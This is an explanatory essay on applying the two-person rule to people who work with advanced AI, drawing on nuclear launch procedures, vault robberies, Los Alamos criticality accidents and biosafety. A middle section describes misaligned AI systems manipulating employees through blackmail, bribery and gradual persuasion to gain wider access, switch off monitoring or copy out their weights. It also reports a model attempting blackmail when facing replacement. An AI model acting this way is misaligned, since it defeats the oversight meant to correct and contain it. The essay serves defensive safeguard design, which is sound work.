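# The two-person rule for people who work with dangerous AI systems

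## What the rule is, and what can go wrong when one person is alone with an AI system

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with something dangerous or taking a dangerous step alone. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to vaults, and some laboratories to dangerous pathogens. A few writers on AI safety want to extend it to people who work with advanced AI systems, because these systems may persuade, deceive or unsettle the person talking to them.

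The concern is with cases like this hypothetical one. A researcher at an AI company is alone in the office late at night, testing a model that finished training that week. The model has been useful for hours. Around one in the morning, its answer to a routine question includes a request for access to a second server. According to the answer, the model can't find a fault in the test without that access, and with it the work would be done by morning instead of next week. Everything in the answer that the researcher can check is true. The researcher is authorized to open the server, and no one else is awake.

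The request may well be harmless, or it may rest on an ordinary mistake about what the second server holds. It could also come from a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a misaligned system working inside the company that built it would probably try to escape its restrictions. One way would be to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside computer. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The researcher cannot tell from the text on the screen whether the request is harmless or the start of such an attempt.

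An AI system's operator is the person who talks to it or runs it. A gatekeeper is an operator who can also release the system or widen its access, as this researcher can.

### Presence, help and approval

Three different arrangements go by similar names, and each would change that night in a different way.

Under a strict two-person rule, people can access a place, material or system, or take an action, only when two authorized people are present or approve. A glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a demanding version, *two-person control*, in which at least two authorized people keep the material under continuous surveillance and control. Each must know the security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to ensure that no lone individual has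 unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or another crucial asset. NIST's definition requires the second person to do more than be in the room. In the researcher's case, that person would have to be a colleague at the same screen who knew what was on the second server and why the model did not already have it.

A buddy rule forbids working alone, so that someone else can notice trouble, stop the work or fetch help. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, defines a "buddy system" in *Hazardous waste operations and emergency response* as a way of organizing a work group so that at least one other member observes each employee. The stated purpose is rapid assistance in an emergency, and the definition does not mention theft or sabotage.

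Guidance varies widely on how close the buddy has to be. NCI Frederick's *Working Alone* (2011), a safety notice for laboratory staff at a campus of the US National Cancer Institute, counts people as working alone if they are out of sight or earshot of others for more than a few minutes at a time, or if nobody knows that they are by themselves, what they are doing or how long they expect to take. The University of Minnesota's *Working Alone* recommends company but accepts regular checks by someone working nearby. A security guard who walked past the researcher's door every half hour would partly meet the Minnesota advice but fall far short of NIST's definition.

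Two-party authorization is a technical lock that blocks an action until two people have approved it. An organization chooses which commands need both approvals. NIST calls this "dual authorization" in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, its catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, and presents it as a defence against insiders. Because the two approvers may collude, NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty. It also cautions that waiting for a second approval can do harm where public safety depends on an immediate response.

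The catalogue gives "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization, but the two differ. NIST's glossary defines two-person control as requiring two people to watch the whole time. With dual authorization, an approver may be in another building and see only the request. If the company had required dual authorization to open the second server, the researcher could not have opened it alone. But the requirement would not have affected the earlier hours of conversation, and the approver would probably have heard the case for opening the server from the researcher, who by then believed it.

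### What the second person is for

Behind these arrangements lie five separate jobs, and a rule that does one of them well may do nothing for the others.

The oldest purpose of the buddy rule is rescue, because a chemist overcome by fumes cannot call for help. The nearest counterpart in work with an AI system is an operator who has become distressed, or so absorbed in the conversation that someone else has to end the session.

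Catching errors takes more knowledge than recognizing that someone has fainted. A colleague may not know that a command is wrong, which is why NIST asks that each of the two people be able to detect an incorrect procedure. These errors include unintentional mistakes by the model and by the researcher, which are probably what a second person would catch most often.

Security specialists write most about the rule's use in stopping or deterring insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who misuse it willingly, under pressure or because someone has deceived them. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a review written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, covered eight industries, from casinos and drug companies to nuclear weapons. Their assets and outside threats differed, and the insider was the only threat that all eight had in common. A second person makes things harder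 for an insider because they may refuse to go along and may also report the attempt.

The idea is older than nuclear weapons. For a shipment of gold from London to Paris in 1855, a British railway company used safes with two locks and kept the keys apart, so that nobody on the train could open the safes. The locks worked, but the keys were not kept secure, and thieves took some of the gold. As Pedersen tells it, a company employee supplied a wax impression of one key, and the ringleader made an impression of the other, which a railway employee had left in an unlocked cupboard.

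Someone who is not part of a conversation may also notice that it has drifted, that flattery has crept in, or that a refused request has come back later in different words. *LLM Wardens* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. In its user study with 120 participants, private warnings from a second AI model that followed the conversation cut a manipulative model's success rate by more than half. A human colleague who has to stay alert through a long night may do worse than that second model.

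Finally, a second person can testify afterwards about what happened. Pedersen traces this concern to a 1904 report on safe-deposit boxes by a committee of the American Bankers' Association. If a customer said that something had vanished from a box, the company needed people who could testify about who had opened it. The committee, which worried more about liability than theft, complained of attendants who handled both keys themselves, at times with the customer out of sight. Unlike the bankers, AI companies can keep a complete transcript of the chat, but a second person can also report what the operator did in another window and how he or she seemed at the time.

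These jobs partly conflict, because a person has to follow the work closely to catch errors but keep some distance from it to offer an outside view. A colleague who sits through the entire conversation hears every argument the operator hears and may lose that distance.

### How an AI system could turn an honest employee into an insider

In its older uses, the rule applies to inert materials such as plutonium, anthrax and gold. These can injure or tempt people, but any threats or arguments come from other people. Pedersen opens with two robberies that show how effective threats can be. In November 1983, six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport and targeted the two guards who held the vault keys and each knew part of the combination. Another employee had told the robbers whom to look for. They poured a flammable liquid over both guards, and the guards opened the vault.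 In December 2004, a gang held the families of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast. The officials had keys to the vault, and they let the gang in after closing time the next day. The gang left with £26.5 million.

So an honest employee can become an insider overnight, and so can two at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two safeguards together, and both robberies fit that description. An AI system under guard may apply the pressure itself. It needs no accomplice outside the building, and it already talks to the employees every day because the company built it to do so.

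Dassanayake and colleagues divide the ways a system could influence an employee into incentives, persuasion and deception, each with two forms. An incentive changes what it is rational for the person to do. It can be an inducement, such as a bribe, or coercion, such as a threat or blackmail. Persuasion changes what the person believes or values, so that they act willingly. It may use reasons that are valid or at least look valid, or it may exploit emotional, social and cognitive biases. Deception leads the person to a false belief, through false statements or by leaving out evidence against it. A real attempt would often combine these methods. The request for the second server could be deceptive by omission even if every sentence in it were true.

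Writers in this field define persuasion and manipulation differently. Persuasion usually means changing what someone believes or does through argument or appeal, honest or not, and manipulation means influence that works by deception, pressure or exploiting a weakness. Dassanayake and colleagues apply "manipulation" to everything in their scheme, including sound arguments that a misaligned system uses for its own ends. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word only for persuasion that exploits biases or misrepresents information and so degrades a person's decision-making. They treat rational persuasion as its opposite and coercion as separate from persuasion. They add that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart in practice, since a single conversation often contains both. This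 makes the task harder for a second person who is there to notice when persuasion becomes manipulation.

An AI system might need the help of only one employee. In one example from Dassanayake and colleagues, a system learns compromising information about an employee, either because the person confided in it over many conversations or because it pieced the facts together from public sources. It then blackmails the employee into speaking in its favour at an internal meeting, giving it wider privileges, or handing over the weights. Another employee, talented and very ambitious, might accept a promise of great personal gain. The example least like the usual picture of an insider is an employee who acts entirely in good faith. The system convinces this person that its interests count morally and that the current restrictions are incompatible with treating it decently. Dassanayake and colleagues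 take no position on whether such a claim could be true, but they point out that a system could make it insincerely and win a helper who believes he or she is doing the right thing. Employers screen staff for sensitive posts by checking for problems such as debts, criminal records and poor mental health, and someone who acts from conscience may pass every check.

Dassanayake and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which an AI system gradually persuades a whole team. A system that does safety research first earns trust by being helpful. It then presents requests for broader access as a way to speed up safety work. When researchers hesitate to switch off monitoring, it points to the suffering that delay might cause and asks, "doesn't my track record demonstrate good faith?" It tailors its appeals to what it has learned about each person. In time, an informal network of colleagues argues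 on its behalf, thinking that they are advancing safety, and eventually someone grants it access to its own weights, supposedly for a safety evaluation. A second person drawn from that team would offer little protection, because he or she would have come to the same opinion months earlier, with no sign of collusion to detect.

Dassanayake and colleagues expect a capable system to try manipulating employees because people are often the weakest point in computer security and the system would easily identify this weakness. They also cite a test by Anthropic, an AI developer, in which its model Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. The result shows that a model may produce blackmail when a scenario invites it, but not that a real engineer would have given in. They base their view of the chances of success on experiments in which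 language models were about as persuasive as people, and on features of the setting. A system does not tire, it can approach many employees, and the work is so technical that colleagues may struggle to see through a false explanation. In mid-2025 they judged that models probably could not yet sustain a campaign of manipulation in the real world. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgment is more dated than the rest of their argument.

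El-Sayed and colleagues give a more general account of why conversation with AI is a new kind of risk. A system can adjust its approach to each reply. Over a long exchange, it can shift a person's views in steps too small to notice. And there are far too many conversations for people to review. The first two points apply directly to a researcher working alone, who has spent hours supplying replies and has nobody to compare impressions with.

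None of this requires superpersuasion, the ability to persuade far better than the most skilled humans. People disagree about whether that is possible. The economist Bryan Caplan said in a 2023 interview that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, an essay on how developers might protect their staff, quotes the remark and largely agrees with it. The essay is mainly concerned with a more gradual method, long used by human con artists, in which a charming system builds trust, reports selectively and later exploits that trust.

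### A rule argued by analogy

The AI version of the two-person rule is mostly a proposal. The essay recommends "pair prompting", in which two people take part in every conversation with a new model, but it has no results to cite. Most of the support for the idea comes from analogies with vaults, warheads and laboratories.

The analogy with guarding warheads partly holds. Two-party authorization was already a computer safeguard, and a lock on the model weights works the same way whether the person asking for them is a thief or an employee whom a model has persuaded. The analogy is weaker for conversations with the AI system, because the system can also talk to the second person, while a warhead cannot talk to a guard. It is hard to find out how much this matters. The essay concedes that such protective measures are difficult to test at present because superpersuasive systems are not readily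 available for experiments and the most persuasive people probably cost too much to hire.

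## Nuclear weapons: the strictest two-person rule

The United States had nuclear weapons for more than a decade before it required two people to handle them. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the research institute RAND, recalled that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to one. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* reproduces a recollection that his study recommended coded locks on weapons and two people in charge of critical controls at all times. By the end of the decade the armed forces had a "two-man rule", which the encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* describes as a guard against "a single deranged officer" or an unauthorized civilian setting off a weapon. Coded locks followed in 1962.

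### Who counts as the second person

The US Air Force now calls its rule the two-person concept. According to its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the purpose is to minimize and detect opportunities for a lone individual to perform an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. A critical component is a part that could contribute to a launch if someone bypassed it or tampered with it. The wording covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

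A team needs at least two people authorized by the commander. Each must be certified as personally reliable, know the safety and security requirements of the task, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Each must also have completed the training and been assigned the task as a duty. An instructor gives the training before the person starts work and again every 15 months. It ends in a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80%, and anyone who fails must retrain and take a different test.

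The ability to detect a wrong act is the hardest of these conditions to meet. When a specialist who does not qualify for a team has to do a job near a weapon, a full two-person team escorts the specialist and must understand the work well enough to notice if the specialist does something wrong. Team members must also take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop a wrong act, and then report it. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team.

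A no-lone zone is an area where the two-person rule applies because it contains a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. Signs mark the zone only at its inner entrances, so that nobody outside can tell where the weapons are. The guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. The Air Force defines opportunity as enough time and physical closeness to tamper, so a momentary breach that gave no one an opportunity is not a violation. For the same reason, a member of a larger group may use a lavatory inside the zone, out of the others' sight, if it gives no access to the weapon.

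Under "split-handling", the Air Force divides the parts of the launch function so that neither an individual nor a complete, qualified two-person team can reach all of them. "Split-knowledge" divides information in the same way. One approved way to store critical components is to put two padlocks on every entrance and ensure that no one person can open both.

The Air Force also commissions studies of how someone could defeat the safeguards and launch a weapon without authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) permanently bars anyone who has had access to these studies from serving on a two-person team that controls, operates or maintains an assembled weapon system, though they may supervise one. Officials must warn people of the restriction beforehand, and anyone who would rather keep the hands-on work can decline access without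 penalty. This keeps detailed knowledge of the weak points away from the people who could use it.

### From the order to the launch

Crews for the Minuteman III, the land-based missile of the US nuclear force, work in underground launch control centers. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires two certified officers to be on duty together, one of them the crew commander. Both learn the whole procedure. University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes a course in which trainees completed 25 to 30 sessions in a launch simulator before joining a base. The two officers are still not quite equals, because commanders train their deputies on the job, as Wiese reports in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. A deputy therefore has to be ready to catch a mistake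 by his or her own teacher.

One officer at a time may sleep. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act when the container with the authenticators is unlocked, when someone may have compromised the codes, or when the blast door is not secure. Both must also be awake when they have a visitor, although a visitor could in principle serve as an extra witness. One officer may still sleep during visits from a few senior commanders who come alone, hold reliability certification and have never had access to the studies of unauthorized launch.

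When a launch order arrives, the officers compare it with the authenticators, secret codes already stored in the launch center. Both officers have to authenticate the order before they send any command to a missile. This protects against accidents, such as a garbled or misread message, and against an order forged by someone without the codes.

Next they need the keys. In the older launch centers described in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the crew opened a small red steel safe that held two launch keys. It had a lock for each officer, so a disturbed or malicious officer could not take the keys while the other slept. The commander then called out codes from the message and the deputy repeated them, which gave each a chance to notice the other's mistakes.

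The officers turned the keys at the same moment, in switches 12 feet (3.7 metres) apart. The distance prevented an officer who had gone mad or changed sides from turning both keys together, even if he killed the other officer and took his key. On today's equipment, according to Wiese, the crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, which one person cannot do alone.

None of this would stop two officers who had agreed to launch or were being forced to at gunpoint. The Brink's-Mat robbers got into the vault by threatening both key-holders at once. The Air Force therefore requires a second "vote" from somewhere else, so a gunman would need to control two crews in two places. National Park Service historians explain in their account of Delta One, a launch center that is now a museum, that the vote could come from another launch center or from an airborne command post.

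A senior code controller told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves," but the safety rules describe a somewhat weaker barrier. A single launch command starts a timer, which must run for at least 30 minutes so that other centers can notice the command and cancel it. The wording implies that the command could eventually take effect if nobody cancelled it, so at least two centers in a squadron must normally be able to monitor every missile and block its launch. If only one center still can, its launch panel may carry only the code that blocks a launch in ordinary conditions, and neither officer there may sleep.

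The rules for handling codes add some protection against coercion. No individual, courier team or installation team may have a combination of codes or coding devices that reveals everything needed to enable or launch a weapon, so kidnapping one team would not be enough.

The system also has to work when the president does order a launch, so an officer's refusal cannot be final. Several launch centers together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if the crews on the ground cannot or will not. The two officers' job is to establish that the order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise, so the procedure does not protect against a reckless order that the president has properly given.

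### Screening the people the rule relies on

A second person is a safeguard only if they are fit for the role. The Defense Department therefore uses the Personnel Reliability Program to decide who may work with nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. Only people certified under the program may join a two-person team.

ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists mental stability and alertness, technical competence and reliability among the program's standards. The program divides jobs into "controlled" positions, which require a Secret clearance, and "critical" positions, which require Top Secret. Investigators recheck each person's background every five years, according to The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*. Evaluation is continuous between these checks. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability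 Program (PRP)* (2024) requires certified military personnel to take a drug test every calendar year. The Defense Department also trains medical and other staff in the program's purpose, and staff who learn of a security problem with a certified person must tell the certifying official.

Without screening, the two-person rule would leave two gaps. A colleague who is drunk, ill or bribed may fail to object. The Air Force also worries about people who would refuse a valid order, and a second person makes refusal more likely because either can hold back. The manager of the screening program at one missile base told Wiese that the program weeds out both people more likely to attempt a launch without orders and people less likely to turn their keys when ordered. He added that those who pass remain open to the same temptations as everyone else.

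### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. When officials questioned the whole crew force there, 17 officers admitted to at least knowing about shared test material. None of them had reported it, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

The numbers grew over the next two months. By March, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), investigators had implicated 100 of the roughly 200 missile officers at the base and cleared nine of the 100. An internal inquiry had examined 88 cases and substantiated 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79: 28 had both sent and received answers, 30 had received test information, nine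 had asked for answers and got them, four had only sent them, and others had known but said nothing.

Four officers at the center of the group sent answers to the rest by text message and photograph. The phones held signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. Each officer took three tests a month, with about 30 questions per test. The pass mark was 90%, and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear forces involved, said that none of the officers had needed help to reach it. They cheated to get 100%, because commanders pressed for perfect scores and in some cases used the scores alone to decide promotions.

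Air Force investigators discovered the cheating by chance when they found test material on the phones of three Malmstrom officers they were investigating in a drug case. All three belonged to the central group of four, and a reliability program that included drug testing was supposed to catch people like them. "If one person had spoken up, this could have been very different," said Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force.

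James and Wilson blamed a culture of perfectionism, but Wilson also thought the cheating would probably never have happened without the central four. The investigation report gives reason to doubt Wilson's second claim. Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* recounts that 60.2% of respondents to a survey for the inquiry agreed to some extent that squadron leaders had known of improper behavior, and another 10.4% declined to answer. The investigation also found evidence that instructors at the training base had led students to expect help on tests in their first posting. Officers facing discipline had a motive to blame their superiors, and "improper behavior" is vague. Still, three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired officer, inferred that they had adopted habits they found on arrival.

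Wilson said that the cheating never put the weapons at risk, and nobody has reported a crew that broke the launch rules together. But the case bears on two assumptions behind the two-person concept. The first is that each officer knows the job, and the proficiency tests were part of the evidence for that. The second is that an officer who sees a colleague break a rule will report it. At Malmstrom, dozens of officers saw colleagues break the rules over two years and did not report them. If the base had assigned its crews at random, about one crew in five would have consisted of two implicated officers.

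The officers had the same incentive, commanders and idea of what it meant to help a friend, so adding more of them to a crew would have done little good. The political scientist Scott Sagan has a general theory of how such added safeguards can fail. The Air Force removed nine commanders and accepted the resignation of the head of the missile wing. It also made the tests pass-or-fail, which took away the reward for a perfect score.

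### What carries over to an AI system

The demand for equal competence applies directly to routine AI work, where the Air Force's standard would rule out a pair of new employees. It is harder to apply to research. A missile crew must follow written procedures exactly, so a wrong act is a departure from the checklist. Two experts exploring a new model's behavior have no such checklist, and both may miss a wrong step.

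Splitting the means between people transfers more easily to AI. Two-party authorization for model weights is already a form of this, and an AI company could go further with split-handling, so that even an operator and an approver together could not release a model. Before the Air Force simulates a launch with real missiles, a two-person team from outside the maintenance crew must check in person that the first-stage ignition cable is disconnected. An AI company could likewise have people who did not build a test environment check that it has no route to the internet.

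The ban on combining hands-on access with knowledge of the weak points is harder to apply to AI companies. A company could keep employees who study ways around its safeguards out of the approval role. It would have more trouble keeping that knowledge from a model that helps write or review its security software.

Screening for AI work would have to rely more on continuous evaluation than on background checks, which may miss an employee who acts from conscience. An employee's attitude to the model may change only after months of working with it. The Malmstrom case suggests that colleagues may not report the change, especially if they have come to feel the same way.

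The largest difference from nuclear weapons is that an AI system can generate arguments that sway the people overseeing it. A launch order contains no reasons for the officers to weigh, and they can reject a false order because its codes do not match, however plausible it looks. In the earlier case of the second server, the researcher has nothing like the sealed authenticator to check the model's explanation against, and a colleague who reads the explanation has no better way to check it. The closest substitute would be a list of permitted access, written before the test by people who do not talk to the model and stored where the model cannot change it. The researcher could then refuse access to the second server because it was not on the list, without having to refute the model's explanation.

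The second launch crew is harder to reproduce for AI work. It is in a different place, so a frightened or deluded crew cannot easily persuade it to launch. But an AI system that many employees use could try to persuade the researcher and the approver separately.

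## Research laboratories: accidents while working alone, and the anthrax letters

Research laboratories have had two reasons for not letting people work alone. The older one is that a person working alone may have an accident. The other is that an insider may steal or misuse dangerous material, a worry that grew in the United States after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001.

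Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had two fatal accidents with the same sphere of plutonium, nine months apart. The physicist who died in the first was working with only a guard in the room, while the one who died in the second had seven other people with him.

### Harry Daghlian, August 1945

The 6.2-kilogram sphere was slightly too small to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, because too many neutrons escaped through its surface. Physicists surrounded it with material that reflected neutrons back, to find out how much they needed to sustain the reaction. They call an assembly at that point "critical". A little beyond that point, the reaction grows so fast that it releases a burst of radiation.

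People did these experiments by hand, standing next to the plutonium. *What Has Happened to the Survivors* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979) explains that the scientists in charge did not trust the remote controls of the time and feared that a failure could cause a small nuclear explosion. A careful person seemed safer, and hundreds of the experiments went well.

By the evening of August 21, 1945, the laboratory had completed two similar experiments and scheduled another for the next morning. Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, started it at 9:55 that night instead. He stacked 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around the sphere. As he moved the last brick of the fifth layer into place, the counters showed the number of neutrons rising fast. He tried to pull the brick back, but it slipped from his hand and fell onto the middle of the stack. He pushed it off and took part of the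 stack apart. He estimated that he stayed near it for at least ten minutes. He died on September 15.

The guard was sitting at a desk 10 to 12 feet away with his back to the experiment, reading a newspaper, when the flash lit up the page. He was there to guard the building and had no part in the physics, so he could not have warned Daghlian against adding the fifth layer. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, notes that nobody independently observed the accident, since Daghlian died and the guard had not seen it happen. Daghlian had also dismantled the stack, so investigators could not reliably reconstruct the events.

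The guard received about a tenth of Daghlian's radiation dose. He was healthy for 28 years and died of leukemia in 1978. One case cannot show that the radiation caused the disease, but the guard had been exposed to a risk and could do nothing to reduce Daghlian's risk.

A second physicist might have done more, most likely by asking earlier in the evening why the experiment could not wait until morning. Daghlian had read the counters correctly and was already withdrawing the brick when it slipped, and a colleague could hardly have caught it.

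Accounts differ on whether Daghlian broke a rule by working alone. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists*, the laboratory revised its procedures after his accident to require that at least two people be present. Malenfant, who worked at Los Alamos, also says the ban on doing hazardous experiments alone came after the accident. The Nuclear Museum, however, says Daghlian violated safety protocols by returning to the laboratory that night. Perhaps working alone was against custom before anyone wrote down a ban. Because the more specific accounts date the formal rule to after the accident, it is safer not to say that Daghlian ignored a two-person rule.

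### Louis Slotin, May 1946

The rule was in place by the following spring, and on May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin had far more people in the room with him than it required. Slotin led the group that did these experiments and was about to leave for the atomic bomb tests at Bikini. The physicist Raemer Schreiber was also in the room, checking bomb parts at a bench. Malenfant reprints the account Schreiber wrote a week later.

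Alvin Graves, who was taking over Slotin's work, asked him to demonstrate a critical assembly. Slotin first said he didn't have the right materials, but then remembered the plutonium cores Schreiber was using and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber replied that he would leave if it was going to take two minutes, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. Schreiber explained that he wasn't serious, because everyone had confidence in Slotin's ability and judgment.

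This time the reflector consisted of beryllium shells that fitted around the sphere. According to Hempelmann and colleagues, Slotin first rested the upper shell on aluminum spacers an inch thick. He then held the shell with his left thumb through a hole in the top, removed the spacers and let one edge touch the lower shell, while a screwdriver held up the other side. He was working the screwdriver outwards to narrow the gap when it slipped and the shell dropped.

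Schreiber turned at a noise or sudden movement, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw off the upper shell at once, which stopped the reaction, and his body partly shielded Graves, who was standing behind him. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) recounts that Slotin immediately noticed a sour taste and a burning sensation in his left hand. He received about four times Daghlian's dose and died nine days later. All seven others received significant doses, and Graves's was the highest.

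Schreiber defended Slotin against any charge of criminal negligence. He wrote that the monitors were running, that Slotin had provided wedges as a safety device, and that enough observers were present who, "by their silence, agreed" to the procedure. If anyone tried to establish legal responsibility, he wanted it shared equally among everyone in the room, himself included, except the guard and one colleague, because the rest had known enough to protest and none of them had.

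But the silence did not mean that several experts had examined and approved the procedure. Schreiber was busy with his own measurements. He expected the approach to the critical point to be slow and planned to turn around and watch when it became interesting. He also assumed that Slotin had done this before and knew how far he could safely go. Graves had come to learn, so he was poorly placed to correct his teacher. Two of the others were operating the instruments.

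Schreiber's account of the wedges shows how much an expert in the same room may miss. He thought the wedges had been in place and had failed, but Hempelmann and colleagues describe Slotin removing the spacers himself before he used the screwdriver. If the wedges and spacers were the same pieces, the witness best able to judge the experiment had not seen Slotin remove its main safety device. Schreiber did warn that he could not swear to every detail.

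After the screwdriver slipped, an onlooker could do nothing. Schreiber believed that the neutrons had increased too quickly for any automatic safety device he had seen at Los Alamos to stop the reaction. An objection could have helped only in the few minutes before, and it would have meant telling the laboratory's leading specialist, in front of his successor, that he was doing it wrong. According to APS News, the physicist Robert Wilson had seen an earlier near miss and protested to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, but then let the matter drop.

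A similar situation could easily arise at an AI company. A senior researcher might give a new model an extra permission to show colleagues what it can do. With five people watching, each may assume that someone else has checked what the permission allows. Under a rule based only on the number of people present, this would count as safer than the same demonstration with one attentive colleague.

### What Los Alamos changed

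Schreiber expected little from another set of rules because he thought Slotin had "nominally complied with" the existing ones. Others at Los Alamos thought Slotin had disobeyed them. Schreiber proposed more than having someone else present. He wanted anyone planning a new assembly to send the plan well in advance to several responsible people, any of whom could veto it or ask for clarification. During the work, one or more observers would be assigned to stop anything they considered hazardous. People with no part in the experiment would leave the room. He also suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous about the experiments.

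The laboratory went further and banned hand assembly altogether. *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (Paxton, 1983) describes the system that replaced it. From 1947, operators worked from a control room a quarter of a mile from the plutonium or uranium. Management had to approve a detailed procedure before each experiment. One named person monitored safety, but any member of the crew could stop an experiment they thought unsafe. Over the next 35 years, these operations caused no deaths or disabling radiation injuries.

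Distance probably deserves most of the credit for protecting people. In April 1952, two people at Los Alamos independently calculated how many uranium plates they could safely bring together, but both made the same kind of mistake, so the second calculation gave no protection. They also omitted a graph that the regulations required and that would have shown the danger. The plates went critical, and the machine separated them automatically. Nobody received any radiation, because nobody was near.

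A competent partner might well have prevented some accidents. In April 1953, an operator at Sarov, a Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, broke the regulations by working alone while most of his team of about ten was at lunch. The experimental plan called for steel stops 10 millimeters thick to keep two parts of an assembly apart, but he installed 5-millimeter stops by mistake. The resulting chain reaction melted part of the plutonium core, but he was in a separate control room and escaped serious harm. A second person could have checked the thickness of the stops against the written plan without any special insight.

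Bringing in another person can also cause an accident. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in December 1978, an operator was moving plutonium ingots between containers that were limited to one ingot each. Under pressure to finish, he asked a colleague to help, which the procedures forbade. The colleague had no written instructions and put an ingot into a container that already held one. The first operator came back, assumed without looking that his colleague had done as he asked, and added two more. The last one set off a chain reaction. Surgeons amputated his arms up to the elbows, and seven other people received significant doses.

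The helper in Siberia was there to speed up the work, and neither man checked what the other had done. Malenfant, writing with fifty years of hindsight, separates helping from checking more carefully in his recommendations. All the designated operators must agree before an operation goes ahead, and if they cannot, they suspend it until someone independent has reviewed it. In an emergency, they follow a senior operator named in advance. Malenfant would also keep safety overseers out of the room unless they have at least as much experience as the operators. He wants someone to verify each step independently because one person may misread the measurements.

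The right to stop is the easiest of these measures to copy in work with AI systems. A company could let each person in a test session end it without first convincing the others. This would matter most when the model has produced a persuasive argument for continuing, because the observer could act on a suspicion and discuss the argument later, when neither person is under pressure to answer the model.

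### Buddies in maximum-containment laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes use a scale of four biosafety levels. Level 4, or maximum containment, is for pathogens such as the Ebola virus, which can kill and may have no reliable treatment. In many of these laboratories, people wear full-body suits supplied with clean air through a hose. The pressure inside the suit is higher than in the room, so if the suit gets a small tear, air flows out and helps keep microbes from getting in.

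The World Health Organization's 2004 biosafety manual set a two-person rule for maximum-containment laboratories, under which nobody ever works alone. The WHO considered the rule particularly important for people in protective suits. The manual also called for training in evacuating injured or ill colleagues and a way to communicate with support staff outside. The US biosafety manual, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health last revised in 2020, also calls for these laboratories to have communication with the outside and plans for medical emergencies.

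Despite its name, this is mainly a buddy rule. The two people inside can see each other, and staff outside may watch through windows or cameras and talk to them by radio. A partner can spot a tear in the back of the other person's suit. If someone faints or loses the air supply, the partner can call for help, reconnect the hose and start moving the person towards the exit, which normally leads through a chemical shower that disinfects the suit. The partner can begin much sooner than rescuers from outside, who would first have to put on suits.

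The partner can do all this without understanding the other person's experiment. Both may be doing their own work and glancing across from time to time, much as Schreiber did. The partner would notice a collapse but might easily miss a colleague putting a culture into the wrong tube or stealing one.

### Bruce Ivins and the night hours

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court ever tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, maintaining that he had acted alone.

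That evidence included electronic records of who entered the institute's containment suites. They showed that Ivins had spent unusually long periods in his suite on evenings and weekends in September and early October 2001, including nights shortly before each of the two mailings. According to the Justice Department, when investigators asked him why, he could not point to work that accounted for the time and said he had gone there to escape difficulties at home.

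Door records show where someone was but not what he did there. People who doubt Ivins's guilt have pointed out that scientists do check on experiments at odd hours. An unhappy man may well also prefer being in his laboratory to being at home. A colleague who was with him could have supported or contradicted his explanation. An innocent scientist has as much reason to want such a witness as an investigator does. The bankers who wanted witnesses at the opening of safe-deposit boxes had a similar concern.

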